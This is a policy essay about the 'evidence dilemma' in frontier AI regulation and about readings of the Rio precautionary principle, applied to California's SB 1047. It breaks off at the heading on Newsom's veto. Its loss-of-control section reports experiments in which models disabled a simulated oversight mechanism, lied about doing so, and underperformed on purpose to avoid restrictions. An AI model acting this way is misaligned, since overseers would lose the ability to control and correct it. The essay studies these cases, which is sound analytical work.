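# The Evidence Dilemma in Frontier AI Policy and the Argumentative Precautionary Principle

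## What is the evidence dilemma in frontier AI policy?

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on a risk before the evidence is clear and waiting until action may come too late. The term is used in the debate over general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is the trained mathematical core, and a system is the product that developers build around one or more models. For example, GPT-4 was a model, and the ChatGPT app was a system that ran on it. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The frontier moves whenever a developer builds something better, so findings about last year's frontier models may not hold for this year's.

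The term "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments agreed to support at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the January 2025 edition, including a panel of advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The British government ran the secretariat but gave the writers full discretion over the content. None of the editions recommends a policy. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) leaves policymakers to balance the opportunities against the risks and decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves.

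Governments have roughly three options. Licensing means requiring official approval before a developer trains or releases a model. Monitoring means requiring registration, testing, reporting or disclosure, but not approval. (Engineers also use "monitoring" to mean watching a model in use, which is only one of the things a monitoring law could require.) Waiting means imposing no new duty until stronger evidence of harm appears. While a government waits, tort, contract and criminal law still apply to developers and research continues, but no one is required to produce evidence.

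### Acting too early and acting too late

According to Bengio, the dilemma arises because general-purpose AI sometimes advances rapidly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an imminent advance without much scientific evidence. Measures they take on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could "even make mitigation impossible". As an example of a risk that emerged suddenly, he cites students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

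The International AI Safety Report faced the evidence dilemma itself. It covers evidence up to 5 December 2024, but before its publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. There was no public information about the model's abilities outside tests. Policymakers at the time therefore had a strong sign that capabilities were rising, but almost no evidence of what this meant for risk.

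Much of the idea had been published eight months earlier. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that regulators struggle to keep pace with the market and can hardly fill gaps afterwards, because a fix may be outdated by the time it takes effect. The introduction asked policymakers to judge the right level of "prudence and caution" towards ambiguous risks. The conclusion invoked the precautionary principle by name, but only to argue for an "urgent need to broker consensus" and for spending resources on understanding and addressing the risks. The executive summary, however, covers only half of the dilemma, since it warns that a regulatory response may lag behind the technology but does not weigh the drawbacks of responding too soon.

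In the second edition, from February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put less weight on leaps in capabilities and more on the slowness of evidence. Capabilities evolve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. The second edition also treats acting too early as more harmful than the first did. Premature measures had been described as useless at worst, but now acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", and elsewhere in the edition such interventions may be "ineffective or even harmful".

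Entrenchment is a more serious objection than waste, because a useless measure will stay in place instead of being repealed if firms have organised their compliance around it and legislators believe they have dealt with the problem. Bengio and colleagues supply a plausible example in training-compute thresholds, which some governance schemes use to decide which developers have duties. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computation while it answers, so a threshold based on training may miss models it was meant to cover. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, and amending it may take years more.

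Bengio mentions two kinds of framework that "may reduce this dilemma", both of which companies and governments were developing at the time. One triggers specific mitigations when new evidence of a risk appears. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a new model. The first saves the time that people would otherwise spend arguing over the response, but somebody still has to notice the danger soon enough. The second does not depend on anyone noticing a danger, because a lack of safety evidence is enough to hold up the release.

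The established form of such proof is the safety case, which makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to produce. Bengio described the method in 2024: the developer identifies hazards, models how they could lead to harm, and argues with evidence that the product stays below the maximum risk set by a regulator. He thought it robust to both slow and rapid progress in AI. That seems right as far as timing goes, but a convincing case is hard to write. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and tests before release predict behaviour in real use poorly (the "evaluation gap"). A regulator may therefore block every frontier model, including the harmless ones, if it insists on strong proof, and may block none if it accepts weak proof.

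### When waiting is safe

Underneath the wording lies a comparison of three lengths of time. Let E be the time from now until evidence of the risk is clear. Let R be the time that regulators and developers then need to respond. Let H be the time from now until nobody can prevent the harm any more. Waiting is safe only if

E + R < H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evidence of some risk will be clear in 18 months, that a legislature then needs 24 months to pass a law and bring it into force, and that the harm cannot be prevented after 36 months. The evidence arrives 18 months before the deadline, but the law takes effect after 42 months, which is six months too late. If the legislature had already passed dormant powers that a minister could activate in 6 months, they would take effect after 24 months, a year before the deadline. This still counts as waiting, because dormant powers impose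 no duty until someone activates them. Now suppose the deadline is uncertain, with 30, 36 and 60 months equally likely. Waiting without dormant powers succeeds in only one of the three cases, while waiting with them succeeds in all three.

H is the date after which prevention fails, which can be much earlier than the date of the harm. Some developers let anyone download the weights of their models, the numerical parameters that training produces, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the danger is that criminals will misuse such a model, H may fall on or soon after the day of release, even if the first serious misuse comes a year later.

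R covers more than legislation. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, exposed systems for weeks after a patch was available because administrators were slow to install it. Heartbleed had a known remedy, whereas the response to some AI risks would include solving technical problems that researchers have not solved and building regulatory bodies that do not exist.

The three options affect different terms. Monitoring can shorten E if the tests and reports contain what regulators need to know. Licensing can delay H for harms that result from release, since developers can't release a model without approval. Waiting does not change E or H, although preparation can still shorten R, as the dormant powers did.

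The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a response can arrive in time and still fail. It also leaves out the downsides of acting early. If E + R exceeds H, waiting will not prevent the harm, but a particular early measure might not prevent it either, or its downsides might outweigh its benefits. The harm may never come, in which case H is infinite and waiting was right. An estimate of H is part of the evidence regulators lack, and Bengio adds that with incomplete evidence they cannot even know for sure whether a risk has already emerged.

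### An older dilemma about technology

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. He gave the example of the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads to be the car's most serious problem, and it was one that officials could see and address. Nobody could then have predicted the car's larger social consequences with enough confidence to act on them, and by the time they were clear, whole towns and industries depended on cars.

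The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's in why late control fails. In his account, people build their lives and businesses around a technology, so changing it becomes harder over years or decades, though seldom impossible. With frontier AI, the chance to control it may be lost within months, through a jump in capability or an irreversible release, and this may happen before society depends on the technology at all.

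People learned the car's effects through mass use, whereas researchers can learn at least something about an AI model in a laboratory before anyone outside the company has used it. How early the evidence arrives therefore depends partly on policy. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. The worry about entrenchment is the same concern applied to regulators, since a rule can also become hard to reverse before anyone knows whether it works.

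### Cyberattacks: how the evidence grew

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than others, and it changes as evidence comes in. Cyberattacks are the best example. In May 2024, Bengio found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks.

By January 2025, OpenAI's o1, working on its own, had detected 79% of the software vulnerabilities in tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, had detected 21%. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system for finding security flaws, had helped to discover a previously unknown and exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. But on one set of hacking exercises, models working without guidance solved no task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Hackers working for states had reportedly used AI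 to translate technical papers, research published vulnerabilities and help with scripts, but no published system had broken into a real network by itself. Bengio described the risk as growing but "currently limited".

A year later Bengio and colleagues had strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. In the final of the DARPA competition, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. This figure is not directly comparable with o1's 79%, because the tasks were different. Performance remained uneven, with one system placing in the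 top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solving nothing in a professional one.

So within about a year, evidence showed that attackers could and would use general-purpose AI, but not how much difference this makes. Attacks on people's login identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, according to one industry source that Bengio and colleagues quote, but the recorded rise may reflect AI, better detection or something else. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, or whether attackers or defenders would ultimately gain more from it. A regulator can use evidence that attackers use AI to justify making companies report misuse, but needs evidence about the net effect to justify restricting the capabilities themselves, because the people who repair flaws use the same tools to find them.

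The date of a finding also matters. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, when nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an attack from start to finish without human help. Performance on one set of tasks rose from 21% to 79% in four months, so the absence of such reports in late 2025 is poor evidence about late 2026.

Legal limits slow the gathering of evidence on biological weapons. The most informative experiment would compare how far novices get in making a weapon with and without an AI model, but researchers who ran or published it might breach national security law or international treaties. Researchers instead mostly measure how much models help with harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the other relevant data is classified. E may therefore stay long even when models already have the capability. In 2025, several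 developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out the danger.

### Loss of control: what experts still dispute

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that people monitoring them will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A middle group thinks the risk is modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities to undermine human control, and where people will deploy them. Experts disagreed less about the systems of late 2025, which showed early signs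 of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

The early signs come from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A sceptic can fairly answer that the experimenters set these situations up, and that models which behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. The other side worries about the trend in capabilities. The length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months, on average, since 2019.

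Theory does not settle the matter either. Some mathematical models suggest that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would tend to resist oversight, because an overseer who can interfere makes most goals harder to achieve. Bengio points out that a key version of this argument falsely assumes that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely. The observed trends also conflict. Training on human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of unwanted output, but more capable systems seem, at least in some contexts, better at exploiting mistakes in that feedback.

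The timing inequality is less likely to hold for loss of control than for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are frequent and mostly do limited damage, so investigators can learn from each one. Conclusive evidence about a severe loss of control might come only when it happens. E would then be at least as long as H, and waiting would fail however fast the response. Those who expect clear warnings beforehand would reject that premise, and the laboratory results could turn out to be such warnings. But models now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, which makes tests a less reliable source of warning as capabilities rise.

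Bengio comes closest to stating the inequality directly. He considers a future in which progress is extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning that systems merely appear to follow their overseers' intentions. In that future, waiting until the risk is clear "would not necessarily leave enough time" for the technical and institutional work that control would require. Experts dispute both of these conditions, and someone who expects slow progress and detectable misbehaviour can accept the inequality and still conclude that there is time to wait.

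### The precautionary principle

Environmental policymakers faced this kind of choice long before AI, and the precautionary principle grew out of those choices. It is a family of principles holding that measures against a serious possible harm need not wait for proof of the harm. Two short texts from the 1990s cover much of the range of versions.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the better known of the two. Governments adopted the declaration at the United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992. Under the principle, if the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not cover trivial or easily repaired damage, or measures whose cost is out of proportion to their effect. States are to apply the approach "according to their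 capabilities", so it does not require the same action from all of them.

The Wingspread statement, which came out of a January 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmental activists in Wisconsin, goes further. If an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken", even before scientists have fully established what causes what. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not require the measures to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The process of applying the principle must be open and democratic, and must examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

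Neither text mentions AI, and Principle 15 concerns only the environment, so both apply to frontier models only by analogy. The analogy to the choices above is still close. A rule that developers must show a model is safe before release puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as Wingspread does, and licensing is the natural way to enforce such a rule. Rio places no burden on developers and names no policy instrument. Read literally, Principle 15 removes one reason for delay but leaves open what a government should do.

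## What does an argumentative precautionary norm forbid?

If Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applied to AI, a minister could not postpone a law on frontier AI on the grounds that nobody has proved the models are dangerous. She could still postpone it for another reason, such as its cost.

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes prescriptive versions of the principle, which are rules about what to do, from argumentative versions, which are rules about what people may argue. It gives Principle 15 as an example of an argumentative version and calls it "a restriction on dialogue" that, in essence, bars arguments from ignorance. Such arguments conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it.

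Many writers instead call Rio a "weak" version of the precautionary principle and Wingspread a "strong" one. Sandin and colleagues disliked those terms because the two differ in kind, not degree. The terms are also ambiguous, since writers use different tests to tell weak from strong, and a principle can be weak by one test and strong by another. Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management*, found at least four such tests: how much scientific evidence precaution requires, who bears the burden of proof, whether precautions are optional or obligatory, and whether costs and benefits count.

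Industry seems to have noticed the distinction early. According to Sandin and colleagues, the European Chemical Industry Council endorsed a prescriptive version of the principle in 1995 and had moved to an argumentative one by 1999. A trade body has an interest in the argumentative version because it requires no particular measure.

### What Rio lacks

Most prescriptive versions share a structure with four parts. If there is a threat, and it is uncertain, then some action follows with a certain force. To apply such a principle, people have to specify which hazards it covers, what level of evidence short of certainty is enough, which measures they have in mind, and whether those measures are mandatory or merely permitted. Wingspread fits the structure, but Rio fits only half of it:

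| Part | Wingspread | Rio, Principle 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Harm to human health or the environment | Serious or irreversible damage |
| Uncertainty | Cause and effect not fully established | Lack of full scientific certainty |
| Action | Precautionary measures | None required |
| Force | "Should be taken" | "Shall not", but only about using a reason |

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration mentions measures only as something that might be postponed. Its binding words prohibit using uncertainty as a reason to postpone them. Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, concluded that argumentative versions do not fit the four-part structure at all. Ahteensuu adds that Principle 15 does not make uncertainty a reason to take precautions.

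Many international lawyers disagree. *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of a legal study of precaution, argues that a ban on delaying a measure assumes the measure is appropriate, so Principle 15 amounts to an obligation to act. This argument has some merit, since a parent who tells a child not to use tiredness as an excuse for putting off homework assumes that the homework is due. But the chapter concedes that the wording, read strictly, may still allow delay for other reasons, such as social or economic ones. Its case for a duty also rests heavily on environmental treaties and court judgments, most of which use mandatory language. Borrowing only the wording of Principle 15 for AI does not bring in that body of law, so the argumentative interpretation is easier to defend for AI.

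### Neighbouring kinds of rule

An argumentative norm forbids one argument about the available options but doesn't rule out any of the options. A decision rule instead selects an option based on the possible outcomes and perhaps their probabilities. Maximin, for example, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

A burden-shifting rule restricts an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. The standard of proof need not be absolute certainty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, but there has to be some standard. Ahteensuu cites two observers who thought Austria's gene-technology regulators applied such a rule. Officials in other countries were satisfied if there was no evidence of risk, whereas the Austrians wanted evidence of safety. An argumentative norm does not require developers to prove safety. They may go ahead until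 a government restricts them, but they cannot defeat a proposed restriction just by pointing out that the harm is unproven.

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, comes closer to Rio. Under it, lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" an importing country from taking a decision to avoid possible harm. This permits the country to restrict imports without proof but does not require it to. Rio also lets a country choose not to act, but limits the reasons it may give.

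*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes some versions of the precautionary principle as principles about how to draw inferences and what to believe, rather than what to do. One of them would have regulators give evidence of harm more weight than equally good evidence of safety. The argumentative norm does not govern beliefs, so a regulator who thinks a model is probably safe may keep thinking so.

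The norm is even less demanding than an ordinary legal principle. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that a legal principle gives a reason for a decision without requiring it. The argumentative norm only removes a reason against acting.

### The norm as an explicit rule

With "environmental degradation" widened to harm in general, the norm is:

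> When people are deciding whether to adopt or postpone a measure against a threat, and
>
> (a) the threat is of serious or irreversible harm, and
>
> (b) the measure is a cost-effective way to prevent that harm,
>
> nobody may use the lack of full scientific certainty about the threat as a reason to postpone the measure.

Condition (a) determines when the norm applies, and condition (b) limits the measures it protects. The phrase "serious or irreversible" is loose, since a scratch on a table may be irreversible without being serious. It describes the harm, not the act that causes it. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, but the release satisfies (a) only if it might lead to serious or irreversible harm.

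The norm covers the reasons people give, not their motives. If the minister delays the law because she privately doubts the danger, but cites only the law's cost, she has complied. Her critics can still ask whether the cost alone justifies the delay. Perhaps the norm's main effect is to make people rely on reasons that others can check.

### Three readings

How much the norm forbids depends on what it means to use uncertainty "as a reason". The literature has no settled names for the possible readings, so the labels below are for convenience.

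The sole-ground reading forbids citing uncertainty as the only reason for delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such an interpretation, which excludes arguments for inaction "based solely" on the lack of full certainty. The no-weight reading forbids counting uncertainty in favour of delay, even alongside other reasons. The two-sided reading forbids citing a lack of proof of harm as the only reason for delay, or a lack of proof of safety as the only reason for restriction.

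The sole-ground and no-weight readings can give different verdicts on the same argument. Suppose the minister gives 4 points to the protection that a reporting law would provide. Against the law, she gives 3 points to its cost to small firms and 2 points to the danger being unproven, so delay wins by 5 to 4. The sole-ground reading allows her argument because the lack of proof is not her only reason for delay. The no-weight reading requires her to drop the 2 points for lack of proof, and the law then wins by 4 to 3.

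The sole-ground reading is therefore easy to evade by adding another reason for delay, however weak. If the cost were worth half a point and the lack of proof 4 points, delay would win again and the argument would still pass, even though the lack of proof provided nearly all the support for delay.

The no-weight reading has the opposite problem. Any doubt about a threat makes delay look better, so a regulator who gave doubt no weight would have to treat a speculative threat as if it were certain. Governments are unlikely to have agreed to this in 1992. A more sensible version lets a regulator discount a harm for being improbable, but not again for being unproven. If she thinks a harm has a 10% chance of happening, she may value its prevention accordingly, but she may not deduct more for lack of proof, since the 10% already includes that doubt.

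Rio's wording is closer to the no-weight reading, in this sensible version, than to the sole-ground reading. Principle 15 excludes uncertainty as "a reason", and the word "solely" is an interpreter's addition. The exclusion is narrow, however, because it refers to the lack of *full* certainty. An official who objects that there is hardly any evidence, rather than no conclusive evidence, has arguably not used the forbidden reason. The sole-ground reading is still useful as a minimum, since the no-weight reading also bars everything that the sole-ground reading bars.

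Support for the two-sided reading comes from the rationale that Sandin and colleagues offer, not from the text of Principle 15, which concerns only postponement. If "nobody has proved it dangerous" is a bad argument because it is an argument from ignorance, then "nobody has proved it safe" looks just as bad. *Argument From Ignorance*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, describes one person who infers that a product is safe because its toxicity is unproven, and another who presumes that every new product is toxic until someone proves it safe. Julian Morris, a critic of the precautionary principle, defined its weak form in the opposite direction from Rio. In the wording that Ahteensuu quotes, lack of full certainty does not justify "preventing an action that might be harmful". Taken literally, this protects the risky activity instead of the measure against it, which is what Rio protects.

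Defenders of a one-sided norm can answer that it is meant to correct a bias in regulators, not to state a rule of logic. Regulators have often ignored early warnings because nobody had yet proved a causal link, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. On this view, Rio counters that bias, and a norm that pushed equally in both directions would leave it in place. This is a good reply if regulators still have the bias. Some people think they do with frontier AI, while others worry more about premature rules, so the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided norm partly repeats the evidence dilemma.

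### When "no evidence of harm" is evidence

The philosopher Douglas Walton contends in *Arguments from Ignorance* that the argument from ignorance, which textbooks usually list as a fallacy, is a common and legitimate type of argument. One of his examples, discussed in Hinton's *On Arguments from Ignorance* (2018), is a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence against a suspect. This gives some reason to think the suspect is innocent, because the investigators would probably have found evidence if the suspect were guilty. Philosophers usually state the condition for such an argument more strictly. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* words it as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true".

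In *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*, Michael Wreen (2003) also accepts a great many everyday arguments from ignorance. Outside the law they are never deductively valid, but they can be very strong. They fail when people have no information. Someone who knows nothing about a doghouse or who might be inside it cannot conclude that Walter isn't there just because they have no reason to think he is.

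"There is no evidence that this model helps people build weapons" can therefore be a good or a bad argument that the model is safe. It is a good argument, like the one from the FBI's report, if experts spent months trying to get such help from the model and failed, but a bad one, like the one about the doghouse, if nobody has tried.

Criminal courts are a special case because the presumption of innocence makes the step from "not proved guilty" to "not guilty" valid there. Wreen compares this presumption to a rule of a game, which has no force outside the game. An acquitted person may still have committed the crime. Similarly, if a country restricts only models proven dangerous, the other models are lawful but not necessarily safe. The argumentative norm is also a rule for a particular forum. It forbids the step from "not proved dangerous" to "postpone the measure", but implies nothing about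 whether the model is dangerous.

In another example, Walton says that on a firing range it is prudent to assume a gun is loaded unless you know it is unloaded. Hinton objects that this confuses belief with action, because we infer only that the gun might be loaded and act accordingly.

His objection also applies to the account that Sandin and colleagues give of Rio. The minister concludes that the government should wait, not that the models are safe. She may even suspect that they are dangerous, but hold that a government should not restrict a business without proof. This view about when the state may use its power involves no fallacy, yet Principle 15 bars her argument if the threat is serious and the measure cost-effective. So the norm forbids a respectable policy of demanding proof first, as well as a logical mistake, and people who hold that policy need an answer that does more than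 accuse them of a fallacy.

The gun example is also awkward for the two-sided reading, since the firing-range rule seems to restrict people only because nobody has shown that the gun is safe. A defender of that reading can reply that the rule has other reasons behind it, because everyone knows what loaded guns do, guns on a range are often loaded, and people give up nothing by pointing them away from others. How many of those reasons apply to a new AI model is a factual question, and holding back a useful model certainly means giving up some benefits.

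### How much a clean test shows

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between a good search and a poor one exact. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model is dangerous. Let s be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous becomes

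p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so p is 0.2, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It therefore clears 760 of the 800 harmless models. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, it also clears 20 of those, so the probability that a cleared model is dangerous is 20 out of 780, or about 0.026. If it catches only 30%, it clears 140 dangerous models, and the probability is 140 out of 900, or about 0.156, which is not much lower than the original 0.2.

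A test that caught only 5% of dangerous models would flag dangerous and harmless models equally often, so a clean result would leave the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.2. The test would have to catch 80% of dangerous models for a clean result to lower that probability to 0.05.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who started at 0.5 would end at about 0.095 after the better test and 0.424 after the poorer one. Two regulators with different starting probabilities can therefore agree about the quality of a test and still disagree about what to do next, and the norm does not specify which starting probability to use.

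With frontier models, the evaluation gap usually makes the catch rate uncertain too. A regulator who thinks catch rates of 90% and 30% are equally likely should use the average, 60%, which gives a probability of about 0.095. A low false-alarm rate does not imply a high catch rate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists typically try to minimise false alarms, even if that means missing real effects. This makes sense when the aim is to keep errors out of scientific knowledge, but a report of "no significant effect" may then come from a test that would have missed most of the dangerous models.

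The norm allows an official to cite an absence of evidence of danger if it comes from a good test. If a model passed a test with a 90% catch rate, an official who wants to wait can argue that the danger is improbable, with a probability of 0.026, and not just that it is uncertain. She may also cite the poorer test, though it lowers the probability only from 0.2 to 0.156. If nobody has run a test, her only reason to wait is the lack of proof, which the norm forbids her to cite.

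### How plausible must a threat be?

Even 0.026 might be too high for a model that could kill thousands of people. Principle 15 leaves open whether that amounts to a "threat" at all. Its wording implies an upper limit on the evidence, since there is no uncertainty to exclude once a harm is certain, but it contains no lower limit.

Ahteensuu argues that the mere possibility of harm cannot be enough to justify precaution. If precaution needed no evidence, people could invoke it against almost any imagined threat, such as the world ending tomorrow, and against the precautions themselves, which might also lead to a catastrophe. Sandin and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10<sup>19</sup>. They suggest setting a minimum probability or describing the required evidence in words. Sweden's 1985 chemicals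 legislation did the latter by requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation", but such clauses were rare.

Official texts differ widely on how much evidence is needed before acting. Ahteensuu (2008), in *In Dubio Pro Natura?*, compares the declarations of two international conferences on protecting the North Sea. In 1987 the ministers accepted that action might be necessary before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they called for action "even when there is no scientific evidence" to prove one. Someone could accept the 1987 wording and still require quite strong evidence before acting, but under the 1990 wording no evidence seems to be needed.

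A numerical minimum would not remove the difficulty, because a threat can be plausible and still extremely unlikely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicist David Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as analogy, precedent or coherence with what is already known. The difference between plausible and probable matters for loss of control, where the evidence consists largely of theoretical arguments and laboratory experiments. People who accept such evidence will say that the norm applies, while those who want to see real incidents first will say that there is not yet a threat. The norm gives no grounds for correcting those who want incidents, because it has no force until somebody has established that there is a threat.

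### Who decides what is cost-effective?

"Cost-effective" raises a similar problem. In economics the term usually describes the cheapest way of reaching a fixed goal. A regulator can identify the cheapest way without knowing how likely the harm is, but somebody first has to decide how much safety to aim for. Others use the term more loosely for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. The European Commission's guidance from 2000, which Ahteensuu quotes, is closer to this looser sense, since it calls for examining the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible.

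On the looser meaning, whether a measure is cost-effective depends on how probable the danger is, so uncertainty can again become a reason to wait. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the model is dangerous. It is worth its cost only if the probability of danger is above 0.1. At 0.156 the expected benefit is about $31 million and the measure passes, while at 0.026 it is about $5 million and the measure fails. The norm forbids an official to say "the danger is unproven, so we should wait", but she can say instead "the danger is improbable, so the measure is not cost-effective". Condition (b) then fails and the norm no longer applies. Her argument is proper if good tests support the low probability, but if she guessed it simply because nobody has proved the danger, she is still using lack of proof as a reason to wait, which the norm was meant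 to forbid.

To tell the two apart, somebody has to examine how she arrived at her estimate. Principle 15 is addressed to states, so each government presumably judges for itself. Governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and measure, and a government that wanted to wait would be checking its own estimate.

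## Which arguments for waiting, monitoring or licensing does the norm rule out?

The debate over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 is a good test of the norm, because legislators, companies and researchers put their arguments in public letters. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent catastrophic harms from AI, such as help with making bioweapons. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports that the bill would have required companies whose models cost at least $100 million to train to disclose how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. It would also have made these companies liable for catastrophes and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Both chambers passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic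 members of Congress from California.

SB 1047 was mostly a monitoring law with liability provisions. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Arguing against the bill therefore usually meant arguing for waiting, at least on catastrophic risks in California.

All three readings of the norm rule out an argument for delay if no reason for delay remains after removing every premise that appeals to the lack of proof of danger. If other reasons remain, the sole-ground and two-sided readings allow the whole argument, while the no-weight reading allows only those reasons, which must then justify the delay by themselves. An argument the norm allows can still be a bad one, because the norm does not depend on whether the premises are true.

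### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she argued roughly as follows:

1. There is "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or weapons.
2. A legislature should not impose requirements without a sound basis in evidence.
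3. So California should put the bill aside for further study.

Taken alone, this is the argument the norm is meant to rule out, and it fails on every reading. Lofgren might answer that she wrote "little" evidence, not "no conclusive evidence", and that Principle 15 excludes only the lack of full certainty. That defence works if researchers had looked hard enough to find the danger. But she also wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped", and if the tests were that poor, finding little evidence with them is only a weak reason to think the danger is small.

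But she also argued that developers who were liable for what strangers did with their models would stop releasing open ones, on which smaller companies depend. She said that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and that companies might leave California or withhold models from it. These arguments don't depend on whether anyone has proved the danger, so the letter as a whole passes the sole-ground reading. On the no-weight reading, Wiener could ask her to remove the sentence about evidence and show that these drawbacks alone outweigh the protection.

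Lofgren also objected that the bill tied liability to tests and guidance that did not exist yet. This objection appeals to uncertainty about the remedy, and the norm covers only uncertainty about the threat, so the objection is admissible on all three readings. Gandhi disputed its facts in *Setting the Record Straight*, which answered a later letter to Newsom that made the same point. Writing for Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, he said that developers would only have to take "reasonable care", that the bill did not force them to follow guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and that NIST had already published some guidance in July. He added that the shutdown requirement applied only to models still under the original developer's control.

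In that later letter, dated 15 August, Lofgren and seven colleagues complained that the bill concentrated on extreme and hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. To support delay, this complaint needs the further premise that a legislature that acts on hypothetical dangers will neglect demonstrable ones. With that premise the argument is about priorities and the norm allows it, but the premise looks false in this case, since Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, including some on deepfakes.

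Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the best argument in the correspondence when they wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August. (Anna Eshoo was another of the eight.) They repeated that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law, but they also argued that the law would not work. If California restricted the open release of a capable model, someone in another state could release it and Californians could download it. They said the US would do better to control the physical tools that people need to make chemical or biological weapons. This argument would be just as strong if everybody agreed that the danger was real, so no reading of the norm rules it out. In effect, Lofgren and Eshoo were denying condition (b), that the measure is a cost-effective way to prevent the harm.

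### Newsom's veto

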